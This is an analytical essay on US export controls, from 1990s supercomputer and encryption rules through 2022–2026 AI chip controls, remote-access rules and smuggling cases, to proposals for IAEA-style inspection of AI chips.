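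The study's method was clear, but its data were poor. It was limited to about three months, and its estimates of what each job required came from American engineers, who had little need to economise on computing power. Its most important finding may have been that ordinary computers could already do essentially all the basic nuclear weapon and code-breaking work that had justified the controls during the Cold War. Most of the remaining demanding jobs involved processing data in real time aboard ships, aircraft and vehicles.

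Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They judged that the controls were still workable but had become much weaker. They found many military uses for fast computers, but it was getting harder to find extremely important ones that a hostile country could carry out and that ordinary computers couldn't handle.

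### Clusters of cheap computers

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. GAO reported that in 1997 companies sold several high-performance computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without licences. The laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb got 16 IBM machines. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Chinese military research institute bought a Sun computer through a distributor in Hong Kong and later returned it.

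In November 1997 Congress required exporters to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The department also had to check afterwards where the computers were. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

GAO repeatedly criticised how presidents justified higher limits, and found that nobody had worked out what China or Russia could do with faster computers. The report to Congress that accompanied the limit of 28,000 MTOPS discussed 22 military uses, although an earlier study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to that level. The administration had defended the 1999 increase by calling certain computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that GAO could not find in any law or regulation. The 2002 increase was based on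 the assumption that servers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be common. According to IT World Canada, only one of the ten companies that GAO surveyed had such a system.

GAO's most serious criticism, in December 2000, was that controls on individual computers could not stop anyone from linking cheap ones together. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters that scored up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The necessary software was free on the internet, and universities around the world taught the programming. An Indian research centre had built a cluster, and another Indian facility, which was on the American list of risky buyers, was advertising its own design.

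A cluster is less versatile than a supercomputer with the same score. It works well when a problem divides into parts that its computers can solve separately, but slows down when they must constantly exchange results over an ordinary network. Clusters also take more labour to run, although GAO pointed out that India and China had plenty of skilled workers at low wages. Controls could therefore still have some effect on military jobs that engineers could not divide up, but the President's report did not identify those jobs.

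GAO collected twelve ideas for improving or replacing the system, such as counting processors, controlling networking equipment, and attaching devices to monitor exported computers remotely. Most of the ideas did not address clusters. Networking equipment was already cheap and available from many countries. Officials also doubted remote monitoring, because owners could tamper with the devices and the devices could not show what the computers were being used for.

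In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS had come to overrate machines built from ordinary processors. The new measure counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion adjusted calculations a second.

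In the guide's examples, an ordinary processor that performs 5.2 billion calculations a second scores 0.00156 weighted teraflops. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 of these processors scores about 1.6, because Cray's special network joins them closely. A cluster of 256 four-processor servers connected by Ethernet, the usual office network, has the same number of processors but scores only 0.006, the rating of one server. The government had stopped trying to control ordinary clusters and was concentrating on machines that only a few companies could build.

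### Encryption as a weapon of war

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside governments used encryption. Businesses then began to need it to protect communication between computers, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

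According to Vermeer, the NSA first tried to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. When engineers planned a conference on the subject, they received a warning that it would break arms export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA tried talking to academics instead, and they agreed to let it review some research for security reasons, within limits.

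Encryption products were on the US munitions list along with guns and missiles, so companies needed a State Department licence to export them. From 1992 the government readily approved software with keys of up to 40 bits, but usually refused anything much stronger for general sale. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number that an eavesdropper may have to try. The standard that American banks used had 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as much work to search.

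Fast computers soon made the permitted keys almost useless. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days with about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the export version of Netscape's web browser. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student in California, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

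The rules also weakened security in the United States. Many companies did not want to maintain separate domestic and export versions, so some Americans also used the weaker one. Engineers built the weak encryption into common standards, and it stayed there after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using "export-grade" keys and then read the encrypted traffic.

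### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. Manufacturers would put an NSA-designed chip called Clipper into telephones. The chip used an 80-bit key, much stronger than most exports were allowed to have, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority to tap a call would obtain both halves and combine them.

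For this to work, each call had to carry a block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that call in encrypted form. The chip at the other end checked the block before it would decrypt anything. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check used only a 16-bit number. A user could try up to 65,536 possibilities to find a false block that passed, and then use the strong encryption without the police being able to decrypt the call.

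The technical flaw probably mattered less than the lack of customers. Criminals could use another product, and foreign buyers had little reason to choose a telephone that American officials could unlock. AT&T sold few of the telephones except to the government, and by 1996 the chip had failed commercially. Officials kept the principle but renamed it "key recovery" and proposed letting private companies hold the keys.

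### The printed code and the Bernstein case

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of breaking the export rules, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The rules treated printed and electronic copies differently. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing source code, but needed a licence to export a disk with the same code. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this difference to export the source code of a new version as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

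Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. She then held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it let officials block publication without a prompt decision or court review.

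An appeals court agreed 2–1 in May 1999, but withdrew its decision that September so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government changed the rules before the hearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. Bernstein had won every completed round but never obtained a final appeals ruling that bound other courts.

### Why the government gave way

The US government loosened its encryption controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control and allowed exports of 56-bit products for two years if their makers promised to develop key recovery. In 1997 it let banks abroad use stronger products. In 1998 it extended this to insurers, health organisations and online merchants, and dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 new rules allowed companies to sell products with keys of any length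 to most foreign buyers after a technical review. Programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who were determined to have it, because encryption software was easy to copy. This does not explain why the government relaxed the controls when it did, since PGP had been available abroad since 1991. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely did limit worldwide use of strong encryption. Most people used whatever came with their browser or email program, and the government could put pressure on the American companies that made these products.

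A George Washington University survey in 1999 found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 167 of them with strong encryption. American companies could therefore lose customers to foreign rivals without the NSA gaining anything. But few foreign products were as widely used as American browsers and operating systems, so the count overstates how easily buyers could replace American products.

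Commercial need was probably the main reason the controls were relaxed. Banks and online shops could not do business safely with encryption keys that students could break. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Members of Congress from both parties then supported bills to relax the controls. Banks and online merchants received strong encryption before the general public did, which fits this explanation.

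The Bernstein case had a narrower effect. It concerned source code, whereas most of the industry's sales were finished products. The government had also started to relax the rules for those products before the appeals court ruled. But the threat of losing the case probably helps explain why the 2000 rules were so generous to people who published their code. Commercial pressure alone would have given the government little reason to accommodate academics and hobbyists.

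## Controls on AI chips, 2022–2026

By 2006 the American government had stopped trying to control clusters of ordinary computers. In October 2022 it returned to the problem by controlling the processors inside the clusters that train AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Officials said China was using advanced computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, plan military operations and watch its citizens. The government has rewritten the rules almost every year since, mostly to tighten them, but in 2025 and 2026 it also permitted some sales it had previously refused.

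### AMD and Hygon

An earlier deal had shown how much chip technology a company could legally hand over. In 2016 AMD, an American maker of computer and server processors, needed money and agreed to license a new processor design to a joint venture in China for $293 million plus royalties. AMD's partners had ties to Sugon, a supercomputer maker, and to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD kept the design in one joint company, of which it owned 51 per cent. A second company, under Chinese control, adapted the design and sold the chips as Hygon.

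By 2018 Hygon was selling server processors very similar to AMD's own. In June 2019 the Commerce Department put Sugon, the two joint companies and two related organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which controlled exports require a licence. The department linked them to military users and to exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. AMD said it had told American officials about the venture in advance and that none had objected. AMD licensed no newer designs to Hygon, which went on developing processors from the first one.

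General Electric had protected its engine cores by shipping them as finished units. AMD could not protect its design this way, because its partners needed the design itself to do their share of the work. The listing also did not stop former Sugon executives from founding a new server maker, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers, according to TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. The Commerce Department did not list Nettrix until March 2025.

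### The 2022 rule and foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered whole classes of product as well as named companies. It required licences to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to anyone in China, and the bureau warned exporters to expect it to refuse most applications. It also restricted chip-making equipment and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. The bureau explained that China's policy of merging civil and military industry had made it too hard to tell which buyers were civilian.

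The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control chips that never pass through American customs, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai. Under this rule, American export law covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories all depend on American tools and design software, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip in the world. President Reagan tried something similar with the Siberian pipeline in 1982.

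### How to calculate TPP

The current measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it in place of a similar measure that exporters had found unclear. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform in a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. The formula doubles the figure because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number that the chip multiplies. If a chip can handle several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest score.

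Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,840. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for those.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | US policy on sales to China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | Case-by-case review |
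| Nvidia A100 | 4,990 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,840 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Refusal expected |

Like MTOPS, the unit used in the 1990s, TPP depends only on a chip's specifications and largely ignores how fast data moves in and out of the processor. The 2022 rule had tried to allow for this by covering chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, and sold them legally in China for about a year.

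In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below the limit, and packaging them together. The bureau extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries to make smuggling through third countries harder, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes.

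The rules of December 2024 extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. This memory consists of chips stacked beside the processor to reduce the time the processor spends waiting for data. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reported that the government added 140 organisations to the Entity List on the same day. The government also applied the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making tools, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

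A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. Eighteen allies could have bought chips freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries would normally have received none. Most other countries would each have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

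### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia had meanwhile designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. The chip has only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. A group including former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter quoted in Phenomenal World (2025).

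That December Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200, with nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials would judge each application for a chip below 21,000 TPP on its merits, provided that its memory was also below a speed limit. The seller had to certify, among other things, that:

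- its total shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
- exports would not delay any American order;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips;
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test samples before export.

The laboratory can confirm how fast a chip is but not how it will be used. To control its use, the rule relies largely on the buyer, much as the Commerce Department relied on CATIC's promise about the machine tools from Ohio. The conditions have had little chance to work because China has effectively blocked imports of the H200 to make its companies use domestic chips. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

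### Remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still use them through remote access, which means renting computing power in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Companies built data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, partly to serve Chinese customers.

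Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

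Dividing 12 million by the H100's score of 15,840 gives about 758 chips, a tiny cluster by current standards. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the figure at about 750. In November the House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia. The bureau had returned the applications without a decision.

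The rule has several provisions against obvious ways round it:

- It adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning those that share work over a network, as The National Law Review (2026) explains.
- It applies to chips already in place if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.
- It covers training a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
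- It requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the shipment.

The bureau also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and removed two ways for chip factories to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

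Some gaps remain. A Chinese company can apparently still rent chips inside the United States, and no licence is needed for computers used only to recommend videos or products. One operator, DayOne, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. This is probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A generous reading of the exception could therefore exempt a large share of the rented chips.

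The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it had that power. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this argument, which is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice and its years of letting the business grow.

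### Smuggled chips and Megaspeed

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of the country's AI computing power and remote access nearly another quarter, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides roughly a fifth, but its April estimate was more than a third. Such a large change within seven months shows how much these estimates depend on the model used. Chips rented remotely matter more than their share suggests because many are in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

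Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known suspected smuggler. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. ChinaTalk's figure is at least $7.5 billion.

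American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) recounts. The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, along with six other companies, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law, and Alibaba denies diverting chips.

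The department had not added anyone to the Entity List for 13 months before it listed Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It acted after reports that Nvidia's chief executive had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the suspicion groundless. Other reports allege that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau, and Democratic members of Congress are investigating Nvidia's influence. Even if those allegations prove false, the government did not list Megaspeed, which it had suspected for two years, until 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

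According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), former White House official Chris McGuire argued that the listing would have no effect because it did not apply the version of the foreign direct product rule for listed companies. He seems to overstate the problem, because a separate version already covers advanced AI chips worldwide, and sending them to Singapore or Malaysia now requires a licence.

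### How far the comparison with CoCom holds

Two assessments of CoCom differ on how well it worked, but both give reasons for caution about repeating it. Galeev and Sastry conclude that it worked for practical purposes despite constant evasion. They credit cooperation among the main suppliers, which is weaker today. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, think the Soviet economy did more than the embargo to keep the Soviet Union behind. They expect controls on China to spread, leak and divide the allies, and to achieve less than CoCom did.

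President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, promised a "small yard" of restricted technology with a "high fence" around it. Within 27 months the controls had grown from covering advanced chips and tools for China to requiring licences for most of the world. Critics of the Bucy Report had seen lists of military know-how grow in the same way. Controls can also shrink, as they did when CoCom's members cut their list sharply in 1954, and the Trump administration has dropped or relaxed some rules. Recent policy has been more erratic than steadily expansive, which creates its own problem because companies and allies cannot tell which restrictions will last.

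The United States has no equivalent of CoCom's veto. Russia has obstructed updates to the lists of CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the United States has had to negotiate separately with Japan and the Netherlands. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, compared controls without allies to "damming half the river". Lind and Mastanduno argue that trade with China matters more to the allies than to the United States, and that a conflict with China would threaten them less directly.

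The foreign direct product rule partly makes up for this. In 1982 France ordered its companies to ignore Reagan's pipeline ban. Today's chipmakers would struggle without American equipment, and no government has ordered one to defy the rules. According to the Financial Times, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to some Chinese companies soon after the November rule appeared. The rule is less useful against a data centre in Malaysia that already has its chips. The Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, the kind of threat that angered European governments in the 1980s.

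Chip smugglers use front companies much as Richard Mueller did to move VAX computers in 1983. In 2023 the bureau added the parent company of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, to the Entity List, and one Inspur subsidiary later moved its registered address about two kilometres away. In September 2025 the bureau extended its controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made such moves pointless, but it suspended the rule within six weeks. Renting computing power remotely is a new way around the controls, because the Soviet Union could not use an American supercomputer from Moscow over a network.

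Advances in ordinary computers repeatedly made the MTOPS limits obsolete. This has happened less to the TPP limit, although by 2023 Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored more than 4,800. In 2026 the government accepted chips of up to 21,000 TPP because it wanted to allow sales, while the best new chips were still scarce and expensive. The more serious weakness, which GAO identified in 2000, is that a buyer can link many weaker processors together. The November rule deals with this abroad by adding up all the chips in a cluster, but it cannot limit how many chips Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, supplies to Chinese data centres.

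Goodman and colleagues argued in 1995 that no limit should be lower than the speed of the best computer the target country could build. According to McGuire in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Huawei's best chip in October 2025 was nearly as fast as an H100 on paper. By Goodman and colleagues' test, the limit of 4,800 was too low. But AI developers need hundreds of thousands of chips, and Huawei cannot make enough of them. A limit can still do some good if it reduces the total number of chips the buyer has, even when the buyer can make a few equally good ones.

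The comparison with the Soviet Union is weakest on the ability to absorb foreign technology. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model underlying its R1 on Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 came close to OpenAI's best published model in January 2025. Chinese companies have also recruited engineers from TSMC and from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Soviet factories could hardly have recruited from such companies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as equal to the G7 countries and their partners in AI models.

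They also rate the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors, and evidence from Chinese factories supports that view. CXMT, a memory maker, has begun producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. In *AI American Dream*, David Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. China has absorbed AI much better than chip-making, which depends far more on the kind of factory know-how that the Bucy Report recommended protecting.

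China has far more power to retaliate against export controls than the Soviet Union had. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that worries about the consequences of controls could not deter it. Two years later, China answered the US rule on companies half owned by listed ones with sweeping new controls on rare earths, and the two governments agreed to suspend both measures. The Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) carried out the American side of the agreement. McGuire had argued a few weeks earlier that the United States would win such a contest, but in this case it suspended its rule. The control was weak because China could force the United States to withdraw it, however good the chips were.

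### Dependence or a short lead

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others who want to sell more chips argue that China will build its own industry faster if it cannot buy American products. They also argue that sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, which gives Washington something to withhold later. India's response to the restrictions on its Cray supercomputer supports the claim that restrictions speed up domestic development.

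The second part holds only if the buyer is willing to remain dependent. China discouraged purchases of the H20 and has blocked the H200. Chinese companies want the chips, as the applications from ByteDance and Alibaba show, but Beijing can overrule them. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports another worry, that American companies might bring about their own replacement by helping China develop better AI. The dependence argument is probably strongest for rented chips, because their owner can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working even if exports stop.

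Supporters of strict controls accept that the controls may speed up Chinese chip-making in the long run but think the next few years matter more. AI already helps its developers write code and run experiments. If models could build their successors without human help, a company with a modest lead and more chips might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the belief among planners that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most mental work) would gain a lasting advantage. CoCom's supporters valued a lead of several years because it had to last through a long military rivalry, but for someone who expects AI to accelerate in this way, even a few months could matter a great deal.

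Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants a lead for a different reason. He argues that American companies can slow down to make AI safer only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Without a figure, the argument can keep justifying tighter controls without ever justifying a slowdown.

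The atomic bomb is a limited precedent here. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not turn this into lasting control, but having one bomb did not make the next much easier to invent, whereas AI may speed up its own development. The dispute depends on whether it will do so as sharply as Amodei and others expect. If AI improves more gradually, a delay of a few months will soon matter little, while the help that the controls gave China's chip industry will have a lasting effect.

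ChinaTalk expects the remote access rule to delay China by about six months, meaning that Chinese companies would have a given amount of computing power in large clusters about six months later. It estimates that each additional tenth of rented computing that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping more than half of rented computing. The delay to Chinese models could be shorter, since their developers can learn from published research or train on the outputs of American models.

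Early reports of the rule's effects call for caution. Zhipu's next model was already late when Reuters reported on it on 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly be the only cause of the delay. Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, who said that losing all overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September.

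### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than China under each policy. It compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. In the first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, the government enforces the remote access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

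| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Without the stricter measures in the second scenario, the ratio in 2027 would be 6. Rhodium argues that either policy would first have to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals, since China has little reason to accept a supervised service if it can get the same chips without supervision. It thinks the most likely result is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the US government fears retaliation and Trump's advisers disagree. China would continue to build its own industry, while the United States would gain neither much revenue nor a much larger lead.

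Both sides can cite these numbers. Strict enforcement doubles the American advantage in 2027, which matters most to people who expect a decisive breakthrough soon. By 2030, Chinese production matters at least as much as American policy. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leaves a ratio of 5, the same as a deal with slow growth. Controls on chip-making tools and memory may therefore affect the later figures more than any rule about selling or renting finished chips.

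The ratios also count all computing power, regardless of its location or use. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, and China could concentrate a smaller supply on a few important projects, as the Soviet Union did when it gave its military first claim on scarce computers. A ratio of 12 would make it much harder for China to match the whole American industry, but China might still produce one model as good as the best American one.

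## Proposals to inspect AI chips as nuclear material is inspected, 2023–2026

An export licence governs the sale of a chip, but the Commerce Department has had trouble finding out where AI chips go afterwards. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed that inspectors track the chips throughout their working lives, as the IAEA does with uranium and plutonium. Governments would declare their chips, inspectors would check the declarations, and countries that refused inspection could not buy more.

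### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Each plant keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. From time to time the operator takes an inventory, and inspectors compare it with the records:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

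Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, so the apparent loss between two inventories should be zero. For gas, liquid or powder it rarely is, because every measurement contains some error and some material stays in the pipes. At a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent. If the plant handled 800 kilograms between two inventories, an apparent loss of 8 kilograms could be an ordinary measurement error.

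Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A skilled designer would need less of either material. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can hardly afford, so changing the number is a political matter.

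The time allowed for detecting a loss depends on how long a well-prepared country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. One kind of electronic seal holds a container shut with a loop of optical fibre and records every opening. Operators can still try to cheat by installing dummy fuel assemblies, borrowing material from another plant on inspection day, or exaggerating how much material ended up as waste.

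### What inspectors missed in Iraq

These methods work on material that a government has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, but its declared installations at the Tuwaitha research centre filled little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a weapons programme far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch, 2004). Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to the ones they had been inspecting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of what followed, attributes the failure mainly to the safeguards system and less to how inspectors had applied it.

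In 1993 the IAEA began looking for ways to check that a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that adopt it must supply more information, such as details of their uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

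Adopting a protocol is voluntary, and 138 countries had put one into effect by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at selected facilities. An AI agreement would have to be much stricter with those two countries, since their companies develop most of the leading models.

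### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an inspection agency and a treaty to support it. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries followed them, and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of leading AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for nuclear exports.

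Belfield would introduce the agreement in four stages:

1. Manufacturers give every leading chip a unique identity, and companies report each transfer to a registry.
2. The last recorded holder becomes responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
4. Members stop selling chips to countries that stay outside the inspection system.

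Belfield thought the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would cover most of the supply but would not show what smaller buyers did with their chips. Nvidia could have reported its sales to Megaspeed, the suspected smuggler in Singapore, but only Megaspeed could have reported where it sent the chips.

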